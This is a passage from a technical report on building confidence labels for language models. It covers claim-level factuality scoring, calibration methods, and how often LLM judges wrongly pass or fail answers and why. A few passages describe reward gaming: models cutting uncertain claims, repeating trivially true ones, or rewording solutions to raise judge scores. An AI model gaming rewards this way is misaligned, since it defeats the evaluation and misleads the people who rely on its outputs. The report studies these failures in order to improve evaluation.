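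*LoVeC* (2025) uses a fractional label for each sentence, a factuality score between 0 and 1, but a reader can't tell which part of a sentence labeled 0.67 is wrong. Sentences can also be unclear on their own. For example, a judge given only "It drew 90 million visitors" can't identify what "it" refers to.

Some indirect evidence supports using smaller units. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared ways of estimating confidence from how often a model's sampled answers agree, and found that scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. However, they did not train models on either kind of label.

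### Extracting and checking claims

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the answer and lists its claims.
2. GPT-3.5 finds the words in the answer that each claim came from, and a program matches its reply to the original text.
3. The program takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to those words' tokens, and uses it as the model's confidence in the claim.
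4. A search tool retrieves Wikipedia passages about the claim, and GPT-4 decides whether they support it.

The trainer can then label each claim 1 or 0, or give the answer one label equal to the share of its n claims that the source supports:

y = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ

This share is the FActScore of a single answer. Min and colleagues average it over all of a model's answers, excluding refusals. They list three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet all three. Medical or legal advice would fit much less well, partly because one wrong claim may matter far more than ten right ones.

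A claim with no support in the source may still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a system that uses a search engine. About a quarter were labeled unsupported because the relevant Wikipedia page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. Inferring that a claim is false because the page omits it is reasonable for a film star's major roles but weak for minor details.

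Confidence in separate claims can also be combined into a confidence for the whole answer. The average of the claims' probabilities is the expected share that are true, whether or not the claims are independent. Their product is the chance that all are true, but only if they are independent. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses either the average or the lowest value. The lowest value is only an upper limit on the chance that all the claims are true. For eight independent claims at 0.9, the lowest value is 0.9, but the chance that all eight are true is about 0.43.

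### How extraction changes the label

This method depends on the list of claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a good list: each claim makes at most one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the meaning of the original sentence, every person or thing in that sentence appears in at least one claim, and no two claims say nearly the same thing. The World's Fair answer shows how much the share can change when a list breaks these rules, even though the answer and the facts stay the same.

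| What the extractor does | True claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the six claims correctly | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Merges the first sentence into one claim | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Drops the attendance figure | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Adds "the fair was an event" and "the fair had visitors" | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |

Dropped claims are probably the most dangerous error, because they never reach the judge and the labels don't show that they are missing. People can check for them by comparing the list of claims with the answer. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), experts did this for 25 answers that four methods had broken into claims. They rated completeness and four other qualities without knowing which method had produced each list.

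Claims can also depend on each other. If a biography wrongly says that someone was a professional footballer, its claims about their position and club are also wrong or meaningless. Min and colleagues' annotators could mark such claims as irrelevant, and the FActScore formula counts them as failures. For ChatGPT, the annotators marked 50.0% of claims as supported, 27.5% as unsupported and 8.3% as irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest, which gives a FActScore of 58%. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise it to about 65%. Counting them penalizes one mistake several times, but leaving them out ignores false text that a reader will see.

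Min and colleagues also found that later facts in a biography were less accurate, and suggested that models mention well-known facts first and that early errors cause later ones. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested the effect of errors directly. They gave more than 50 models tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a program can check every entry without a judge. They changed earlier parts of the models' answers and measured the effect on later parts. Early errors made later ones more likely, and the correctness of everything written so far mattered more than that of the most recent part. Length by itself caused a smaller, limited decline in accuracy. Multiplying the probabilities that each unit is correct, as if they were independent, would therefore give the wrong chance of a flawless answer in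 matrix tasks, and probably in prose too.

In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that an answer can earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could get more than 80% of their claims supported while conveying almost no knowledge. Their method keeps the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another. For example, it drops "Michael Collins was a pilot" if the list already includes his role on Apollo 11. It also gives a claim more weight if it would be hard to guess from statements that are true of nearly anyone, such as "this person exists".

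One safe sentence can also outscore a detailed, mostly accurate page. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how much of what a model says is supported, not how much it leaves out. The high score is correct for a confidence label, since a model should be confident in a safe sentence. But the score causes a problem when reinforcement learning also uses the share of supported claims as a reward for the answer, because the model can increase its reward by cutting every claim it is unsure of.

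### Calibration claim by claim

*LitCab* is both the procedure above and a training method. Liu and colleagues add one small layer to the model, which adjusts the scores it gives to possible next tokens and adds less than 2% to its parameters. For long answers, they train this layer on pairs of right and wrong claims, with p for the model's confidence in each:

Loss = Σ max(0, 1 + p(wrong claim) − p(right claim))

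The loss depends only on the difference in confidence between right and wrong claims, and it falls as right claims get higher confidence than wrong ones. If a model gives all its claims the same confidence, the loss for each pair is 1, whether that confidence is 0.1 or 0.9. Squared error would instead pull the confidence towards the share of claims that are true. Liu and colleagues report that *LitCab* cut Llama2-7B's average ECE by up to 30%, but the loss doesn't guarantee such a result.

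*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) separates two tests that people had often mixed. A model is calibrated at the response level if its confidence in whole answers matches their factuality scores, and at the claim level if, for example, 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. The paper tested seven models on biographies and two broader sets of topics, using GPT-4o to extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia and Google Search. Models generally appeared worse calibrated at the claim level. One method estimates confidence in a claim from the share of other sampled answers that support it. On Llama-3-8B's biographies, this method's expected calibration error was 10.0% for claims and 5.6% for whole answers.

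Averaging over the claims in an answer can hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose half the claims in each answer have a confidence of 0.9 and half have 0.5, but 70% of each kind are true. The average confidence and the average share of true claims are both 0.7, so ECE is about zero for whole answers even though it is 0.2 for individual claims.

The Brier scores are harder to compare. In the same test they were 17.8% for claims and 3.3% for whole answers, but some of that gap would exist even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the share of correct claims in an answer varies much less than the 0 or 1 score of a single claim. For example, if an answer has eight independent claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being correct, and the model's confidence is 0.9, the expected Brier score is 0.09 per claim and 0.011 for the share. A low Brier score for whole answers is therefore weak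 evidence that the confidence in each claim is good.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to write its own list of claims with a confidence next to each, so no extractor is needed to grade it. A separate program checks the claims against search results. Another language model then changes the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 where the evidence is inconclusive and near 0 for unsupported ones. The middle value distinguishes claims that the sources don't mention from claims that they contradict. The original model learns to prefer the rewritten list, which differs from its own only in the confidences.

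Liu and Wang then train the model to write more accurate claims, without changing how it assigns confidence. Each claim earns 0.4 if it is true and loses 0.6 if it is false. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true, and a model that says too little misses out on reward. Trivially true claims also earn 0.4, so Liu and Wang use a separate judge to reject answers that aren't relevant to the question.

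Liu and Wang used *LitCab* as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B. On FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, the untrained model had a claim-level AUROC of 0.541 and an ECE of 0.162. *LitCab* improved the AUROC to 0.575 but worsened the ECE to 0.212, as one might expect from a loss that only compares claims. Liu and Wang's method reached an AUROC of 0.667 and an ECE of 0.136. On biographies, *LitCab* did better than their method on both measures (AUROC 0.693 against 0.676, ECE 0.125 against 0.189), although their method raised the share of supported claims from 45.7% to 65.9%.

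Abbasli and colleagues work with models that they can't retrain. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words. The confidence in each claim can be the model's stated confidence, the share of other sampled answers that contain the claim, or a mix of the two, and they rescale the result using a set of labeled claims. With GPT-4o, the share of sampled answers alone gave an ECE of 0.006 on trivia questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, stated confidence alone gave an ECE of 0.412, compared with 0.118 for rescaling the confidence in the whole answer. GPT-4o was confident in the misconceptions, so splitting the answer only produced several confident errors.

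Smaller units may make ranking by confidence harder. Amit and colleagues found that confidence from token probabilities often failed to separate correct single units, such as one matrix entry, from incorrect ones, but did better on whole lines. Claims also take more work to label, and the judge's mistakes on them can compound when the labels are combined into a verdict on the whole answer.

### When experts disagree about the score

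So far, this report has assumed that each answer has a true score that a good enough grader could find. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 essay answers, all with the same question, official grading rules and model answer.

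One candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that justified it. The examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10, and three leading judge models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiners and the models all identified the omission, but the grading rules don't cover it. The rules allow 0 to 1 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, and the examiners disagreed about which range applied.

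The examiners' average score is 5.3, which gives a label of 0.53. That is the best single prediction of a randomly chosen examiner's score under squared error, although no examiner gave a score near it. The median gives a label of 0.7. The judge models average 5.7, so they look very accurate compared with the examiners' average but badly wrong compared with any one examiner.

Huang and colleagues' distributions handle this disagreement better, since the label could put a third of the probability on each of the experts' scores of 1, 7 and 8. But the distribution would have to come from several people. Grading the answer repeatedly with one judge model measures how much that judge varies, and here would probably give a narrow peak near 6. A model trained on that peak would learn to assign high confidence to a score that no expert gave.

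Using more judge models doesn't help much either. On the three answers with this dispute, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 22 of 26 judge models scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance, was 0.77 for the three leading judge models and 0.36 for the examiners. On the 12 undisputed answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The gap therefore comes from one strict examiner's scores on three answers to one question, which is too little evidence to show how often experts disagree in this way. But it does show that agreement among judge models can't be taken as evidence that a question has one right score.

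The scores also combine the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning, which a confidence label should keep separate. Under the Thai rules, a right conclusion with unusable reasoning gets at most 1, while a wrong conclusion with good reasoning gets 2 to 4. A model trained on these scores could learn to be less confident in a right conclusion than in a wrong one. Labeling the conclusion and the reasoning separately would avoid this. All three examiners accepted the candidate's conclusion, so its label would be 1, and only the reasoning label would depend on how the trainer treats a missing citation.

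## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

Where careful people can agree on the right grade, a gold set shows how often the judge gives a different one. A trainer needs both the false pass rate (a) and the false fail rate (b), because false passes raise a model's confidence and false fails lower it.

### Building a gold set

The answers used to measure the judge's errors should come from the model to be trained, because a judge catches some kinds of mistake far better than others. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had eleven language models and two string-matching rules grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions, and compared the verdicts with people's. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of one model's answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of what the question asked for. At those rates, the judge's false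 pass rate would be about 5% if one in twenty of a model's wrong answers were incomplete and the rest named the wrong thing, and 34% if half were incomplete.

The judge's error rate can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the programs and models that grade answers in reinforcement learning. In one study, the false pass rate of a judge with no reference answer rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. They present a similar shift in judges with a reference answer as a hypothesis, but recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's answers at the start and end of training.

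Two people then grade every answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict, because a person who has seen "correct" may miss a mistake. Their written rules should match the judge's prompt, or some of the measured error will come from the difference in rules. Thakur and colleagues told their graders to fail "December" when the correct answer was "December 20", to accept extra information if it was true, and to ignore padding. Graders who lacked the knowledge to decide could mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" for later review.

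When two human graders disagree, a third can settle it without seeing the judge's verdict. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, had three graduate students grade every answer without knowing which model wrote it, and took the majority vote. All three agreed on 93% to 99% of the answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but on only 82% to 86% of those to TruthfulQA. Rechecking only the answers on which the judge and the people differ makes the judge look better than it is, because this corrects the human mistakes that count against the judge but leaves those that the judge shares.

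Small human error rates can badly distort the judge's measured false pass rate when most answers are right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and human graders mislabel 2% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. They mark 18 right answers and 98 wrong answers as wrong, for a total of 116. A perfect judge would pass the 18 right answers, so its false pass rate would appear to be 18 out of 116, or about 16%.

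### What agreement figures hide

Studies usually report how often the judge and the people agree, but this rate doesn't show whether the judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. A lenient judge and a strict judge can have the same agreement rate.

| Gold grade | Lenient judge passes | Lenient judge fails | Strict judge passes | Strict judge fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (500) | 490 | 10 | 430 | 70 |
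| Wrong (500) | 70 | 430 | 10 | 490 |

Each judge agrees with the gold grades on 920 answers, or 92%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept their own pass rate but gave out verdicts at random. Here it is 50%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84 for both judges, but their error rates differ. The lenient judge passes 14% of the wrong answers (a = 70/500) and fails 2% of the right ones (b = 10/500). The strict judge has a = 2% and b = 14%. As a result, the lenient judge passes 56% of all answers and the strict one 44%, although 50% are right. The *judge slope*, J = 1 − a − b, measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is also 0.84 for both judges, so like kappa, it doesn't show the direction of their errors.

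Agreement and kappa also depend on the share of answers that are right. If 90% were right and the error rates stayed the same, the lenient judge would agree with the gold grades on 96.8% of answers, with a kappa of 0.83, and the strict judge would agree on 87.2%, with a kappa of 0.54. A judge that passed every answer would agree on 90%, though its false pass rate would be 100%.

Thakur and colleagues prefer *Scott's pi*, which is similar to kappa. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, so it doesn't fully penalize a difference between the pass rates, which is one of the things a study should detect. Scott's pi uses the pooled pass rate instead. In the example above, Scott's pi is 0.839 for both judges, compared with a kappa of 0.840.

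Two judges in their study agreed with people about equally well but erred in opposite directions. GPT-4 Turbo, with a pi of 0.87, gave seven of the nine models a lower accuracy than people did, while Llama-3 70B, with a pi of 0.88, gave all nine a higher one, by up to 7.5 points. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still misjudged a model's accuracy by more than 10 points. Kapoor and colleagues' human check compared overall accuracy and not individual grades, so it could miss grading errors that cancelled out.

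Rank correlation hides even more of a judge's errors. Mistral 7B, used as a judge, scored all nine models too high, by between 4.75 and 18.25 points, but it ranked them in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Someone who only wants to know which model is best could use it, but it would be a poor source of confidence labels, because the model being trained learns the level of the scores as well as their order.

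### How many answers to grade

The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives the number of wrong answers needed to estimate a false pass rate a to within d:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

Estimating a false pass rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 wrong answers (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). Only wrong answers count, so the size of the gold set depends on the model's accuracy. If 60% of its answers are right, people must grade about 960 to find 384 wrong ones, and if 90% are right, about 3,840. A more typical gold set of 500 answers, 80% of them right, contains 100 wrong ones. If the judge passes ten of these, the false pass rate could plausibly be between 4% and 16%.

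The formula fails when the judge passes no wrong answers, because it gives a margin of zero. The upper limit is then about 3/n, so a judge that catches all of 100 wrong answers could still have a false pass rate as high as about 3%.

It also assumes that the answers are independent, which several answers to the same question are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight answers to one question. With m answers per question and a correlation r, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, which here is 4.7. If a judge's mistakes clustered as strongly, 384 wrong answers from 48 questions would give an estimate about as precise as 82 independent ones would, with a margin of 6.5 points instead of 3. Grading one answer to each of many questions is therefore better.

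### Samples chosen by the judge's verdict

When a model is usually right, a random sample contains few wrong answers. People can find more of them with the same amount of grading by including extra answers that the judge failed. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) used this design to check Gemini-2.5-Flash as a judge of short answers. The sample had 20 answers that the judge had passed and 20 that it had failed for each combination of five datasets and two answering models, 400 in all. Two people compared each answer with the reference without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge's kappa was 0.97 with one annotator and 0.93 with the other, compared with 0.95 between the two annotators.

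Chauhan and colleagues concluded that the judge adds no more noise than human disagreement does. But their sample estimates how many of the judge's passes and fails are correct. These shares are not error rates, because the sample holds passes and fails in equal numbers, whatever their real proportions. Let u be the share of passes that are right, v the share of fails that are wrong, and q the judge's pass rate on all the answers. Then:

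a = q(1 − u) / [q(1 − u) + (1 − q)v]

b = (1 − q)(1 − v) / [(1 − q)(1 − v) + qu]

The numerator of each fraction is the share of all answers that the judge misgraded in that direction, and the denominator is the share of all answers that are truly wrong (for a) or right (for b).

The annotators disagreed with the judge on 1.2% and 3.8% of the answers, an average of 2.5%. Suppose 2.5% of its passes and 2.5% of its fails were mistakes. The judge passed 93% of GPT-4o's answers on HotpotQA, but 27% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

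| Per 1,000 answers | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 930 | 270 |
| Of these, wrong answers | 23 | 7 |
| Judge fails | 70 | 730 |
| Of these, right answers | 2 | 18 |
| False pass rate (a) | 25% | 1% |
| False fail rate (b) | 0.2% | 6% |

With the same accuracy for passes and for fails on both datasets, the judge therefore has a false pass rate of 25% on HotpotQA and 1% on the other. HotpotQA has so few wrong answers that 23 mistaken passes are a quarter of them. Kappa also depends on the mix of answers, and would be 0.95 on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers but 0.83 on HotpotQA's real mix.

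Conversion also magnifies sampling error. On HotpotQA, one annotator disagreed with the judge on one of the 80 sampled answers. The estimated false pass rate is 25% if that answer was a pass and zero if it was a fail. Choosing answers by verdict is still a sensible way to save work, but the trainer needs to record the pass rate, convert the results, and grade many more than 40 passes when the pass rate is high.

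### Published error rates

Few studies report both error rates. The table lists some that do, for judges and other automatic graders. The figures for the statute questions come from *Beyond Case Law*, and the others from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Grader | Material | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
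| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | Answers with planted errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak LLM judge | Medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak LLM judge | Science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| LLM judge | Questions about statutes | 3% | 15% | 0.82 |

The figures for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, come from an audit in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper's example of a rule-based failure is a checker that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. The LLM judge had higher rates of both false passes and false failures than the rule-based checker, and its false passes were the bigger problem. For math with a single final answer, a rule-based checker is clearly the better source of labels, although it still fails one right answer in ten.

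Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, these checkers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers to math questions but 42% to 65% of right answers to general science questions. Error rates also depend on how a checker is configured. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measures how often checkers reject right answers without using human graders. It rewrites each reference answer in an equivalent form, so every rejection is a mistake. Four configurations of common checkers rejected between 4.8% and 46.2% of the same rewrites.

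*TinyV* (2025) examined answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. This is the share of fails that are mistaken, though it is often taken for the false fail rate, b. To calculate b, the trainer would also need the checker's pass rate and the accuracy of its passes. *TinyV* counted an answer as right when two language models agreed that it was, which saves human work but misses mistakes that both models make. The rates for the rubric judges have the same weakness, because a panel of stronger models supplied the gold grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models make such similar mistakes that together they are worth only about two independent votes.

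Judge models are reported to lean mostly towards passing answers, with exceptions. AceMath-7B-RM marked 39.2% of right answers wrong. Its low false pass rate is partly a result of the test, which used planted errors that may be easier to spot than a model's own errors. The judge of statute questions also leaned towards failing answers.

The 2024 studies already disagreed on whether judges pass too many answers or too few. Thakur and colleagues estimated two probabilities for each judge, the chance that it gives the correct verdict and, in the remaining cases, the chance that it passes the answer whether or not it is right. For Llama-2 70B these were 0.66 and 0.99, which implies that it passes 34% of wrong answers and fails 0.3% of right ones. For GPT-4 Turbo they were 0.87 and 0.69, which implies 9% and 4%. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless scored most models slightly lower than people did. About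 70% of the answers were right, so the 4% error rate applied to more than twice as many answers as the 9% rate, and the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

Badshah and Sajjad combined three judge models by majority vote and found that they tended to be stricter than people. They tested the judges on 100 answers from each of three models on each of three datasets. The judges passed fewer answers than people did in eight of the nine comparisons and the same number in the ninth. Most gaps were only a point or two. The largest was on TruthfulQA, where people passed 55 of Llama-3.1 70B's answers and the judges passed 48, so the judges must have failed at least 7 of the 55 right answers, or 13%. The paper's kappa figures, which reached 0.93 for one judge on TriviaQA, don't show this difference.

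These rates vary too much for a trainer to rely on one measured in a different setting. A judge with a reference answer can have a false pass rate of 3% or 34%, depending on the model, the subject and the prompt.

### Wrong reference answers

A judge that compares answers with references perfectly will still produce wrong labels if some references are wrong. If the answer key gives Chicago as the host of the 1964 World's Fair, the judge will fail "New York City" and pass "Chicago". Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are wrong, and the model answers 70% of questions correctly, both overall and on those 50. The judge will fail 35 of the 700 right answers, a false fail rate of 5%. It will also pass any wrong answer that repeats a mistake in the key. Such answers are more likely if the model learned the mistake from the same source as the key.

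Errors in the reference answers are common in some datasets. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database-query questions have annotation errors. In another study, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of them were right, because the key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. *TinyV* found three questions with wrong references while looking for mistakes by the checker.

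A gold set can completely miss errors in the reference answers. Chauhan and colleagues' annotators compared each answer with the reference, as the judge did, so a wrong reference would mislead the annotators and the judge in the same way and count as agreement. Graders should therefore record two grades for each answer, one for whether it matches the reference and one for whether it is true. Comparing the judge's grades with the first human grade measures the judge's mistakes, and comparing the two human grades measures errors in the reference.

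A better judge can't fix a wrong reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked. An easy place to start is with questions where several strong models agree with each other but not with the reference. A person should check those against a source, because the models may all be wrong in the same way.

### Control answers

Some tests need no human grades because the right score is known in advance. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges four kinds of dummy answer to each trivia question: one of the references word for word, "Yes", "Sure", and the question repeated. Several judges marked some of the word-for-word references wrong. Llama-2 70B marked many of the "Yes" and "Sure" answers correct, although it agreed with people fairly well on ordinary answers. These tests take minutes, and a judge that makes such mistakes is not ready to label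 anything.

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, used control answers to test a scoring scale for essays on 81 German public-law exam cases. Three judge models compared each essay with a reference solution, which averaged about 7,000 words, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The median of the three, multiplied by 100, was the essay's score. For each case they also submitted three controls:

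| Control answer | What it tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| The case's own reference solution | Whether a perfect answer can reach the top | 100 |
| Another case's reference solution | Whether expert legal prose earns credit when it answers the wrong question | 0 |
| A restatement of the case facts | Whether repeating the question earns credit | 0 |

These were the scores for all 81 cases. Zubaer and colleagues warn that this checks the judges only at the ends of the scale, where grading is easy. The judges were given the correct solution, so they needed no legal skill to notice that an answer belonged to another case.

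Between the ends of the scale, the judges differed widely. Their average scores for the same essays by Claude Opus 5 were 70, 74 and 90. The judges ranked the models similarly and strayed only slightly from the expected scores on the controls. But if their scores were used as confidence labels, a model would learn to state a confidence of about 0.70, 0.74 or 0.90 for the same work, depending on the judge.

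It's hard to use human grades to settle which of these is right, because examiners can disagree widely. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many examiners marked the same law exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average.

When the label is the share of claims that are true, a trainer can build controls whose correct score is between 0 and 1. If a reference contains eight separate facts, the judge should give 0.75 after the trainer replaces two with false ones, and 0.5 after the trainer replaces four. For an overall essay score, the exact value isn't known, but the score should fall each time the trainer removes another section of the reference. If it barely falls until half the reference is gone, labels in the upper half of the scale carry little information.

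## Why judges pass fluent wrong answers

Judge models tend to pass wrong answers partly because they often can't check them. A judge with no reference answer and little knowledge of the subject still has to output a verdict, so it relies on how plausible, polished, long and assured the answer is, and on how closely it resembles text the judge might have written.

A judge that passes wrong answers because they are fluent makes *answer-dependent errors*, meaning errors whose probability depends on features of the question or answer other than correctness. The probability of a *uniform error* depends only on whether the answer is right. The false pass rate averages over all wrong answers, so it can hide that a judge catches nearly every clumsy mistake but passes nearly every polished one.

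### What a judge can tell from the answer alone

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a system that looks up passages before it answers. Someone asked what it usually costs to add a second story to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer and quoted the range.

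The answer carefully declined to guess, as a good system should when information is missing. Nothing in its wording reveals the error, so a more capable judge couldn't find it by reading more closely. Kumar and colleagues tested this with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on claims that people had already checked against source documents. They used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the judge slope J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The best of the three judges scored 0.587 (J = 0.17) without the source, while the worst scored 0.775 (J = 0.55) with it.

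A judge can also use what it learned in training. Suppose a model says that the 1964 World's Fair took place in Seattle, which built the Space Needle for it. Seattle did build the Space Needle for a world's fair, but that fair was in 1962. A judge that knows the dates will fail the answer. One that only associates Seattle, the Space Needle and a 1960s world's fair will probably pass it. *No Free Labels* (2025) found, on 1,200 graded answers, that judges without a reference agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

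This is bad for confidence labels because the questions the judge can't answer are often ones the trained model can't answer either, and those are the questions where a low confidence label would be most useful.

### Length, polish, assurance and familiarity

To show that a feature sways a judge, researchers have to change the feature while keeping the answer's quality fixed. *PromptOps* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists length, fluency and a preference for the judge's own model family among the known biases. It notes that choosing a more capable judge doesn't remove them. The size of each effect depends heavily on how the judge is used.

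The evidence on whether judges favor longer responses is mixed. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) compares good responses with degraded versions of them, so the better response is known without human grading, and reports that judges prefer longer responses regardless of quality. But *Reliability without Validity* (Norman et al., 2026), a large audit of judge models, found a length bias below 0.011 across all its judges. It used a single set of instructions for comparing two responses, so the bias may be larger under others. Both studies concern comparisons, and a judge that grades one short answer against a reference has much less reason to reward length. Extra length can count against the answer if the prompt forbids "overcomplete" answers.

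Translating an answer is a clean test of whether form affects a judge's score, because the content can stay the same. In *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges instruction-response pairs that meant the same thing in different languages, and the scores differed by language. The usual check, whether a judge prefers the better of two responses, can miss this bias. A judge that takes a point off every response in one language can still rank two responses in that language correctly. But its scores would be unfair as confidence labels, since the same answer would get a lower label in one language than in another.

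Wording also affects scores within a single language. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers trained a model to get higher scores from another model that grades each step of a solution. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's solutions, 43% of the gain in score disappeared. If the rephrasing preserved the logic, that part of the gain came from the wording. Some judges also pass answers that have no content.

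Judges can also mark down a correct answer because it contains "I think" or "probably", so a confident wrong answer has an advantage over a hedged correct one. When the label is used to train confidence, a judge that sees "90% confident" next to the answer may let that number influence the label that is supposed to correct it. Deleting the number before grading is easy, but removing hedging words is harder because "Seattle, or possibly New York City" makes a different claim from "Seattle".

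Judges may also favor text like their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that judges recognize and prefer their own output, and later work that linked this preference to how familiar the text is, not only to which model family wrote it. A judge from another company might therefore still find the answer familiar and favor it.

The results of *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests whether judges can check individual steps of difficult mathematical proofs, fit this account. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so it wrongly rejected correct steps about twice as often in GPT-5's work. However, the two models wrote different solutions, and GPT-5's steps may simply have been harder to follow.

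Judges' preference for their own answers seems to matter much less when they have a reference answer. Badshah and Sajjad found no significant sign of this preference when they tested judges on short answers. Judges could also correctly grade answers to questions they had gotten wrong themselves, because the reference supplied what they didn't know.

### Ratings crowd the top of the scale

A judge that scores answers on a scale can be lenient by giving worse answers high scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judge models rated a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts, without reference answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses often averaged above 8, but two of the stronger judges also gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to most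 responses looking good in isolation. If a trainer divided these scores by ten to make confidence labels, the rejected response would typically get a label between 0.7 and 0.8.

Crowding also produces ties. Girrbach and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with GPT-4's preferences, counting ties as agreement in one version and as disagreement in the other. The difference between the two agreement rates is the share of ties.

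| Judge | Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The finer scale broke many of the ties. For Llama3 70B, most of the broken ties became correct judgments. For InternLM2.5 20B, the scale reduced ties by 35 points, but these split about evenly between correct and incorrect judgments, so it broke ties no better than chance.

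The same response could also get different scores from one run to the next. Over ten runs, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Averaging over runs, or over the probabilities the judge gives to each possible score, makes the score more stable. But the scores stay near the top of the scale, so the trainer would still need human grades to interpret a 7.

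GPT-4 compared these general responses for overall quality, which includes more than correctness, so the comparisons are better evidence about scores for long answers than about yes-or-no grades for short ones.

### What a reference answer changes

Giving a judge the right answer or the relevant facts is the most direct way to make it rely less on appearances. Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on 500 pairs from a set of questions that each have one right answer.

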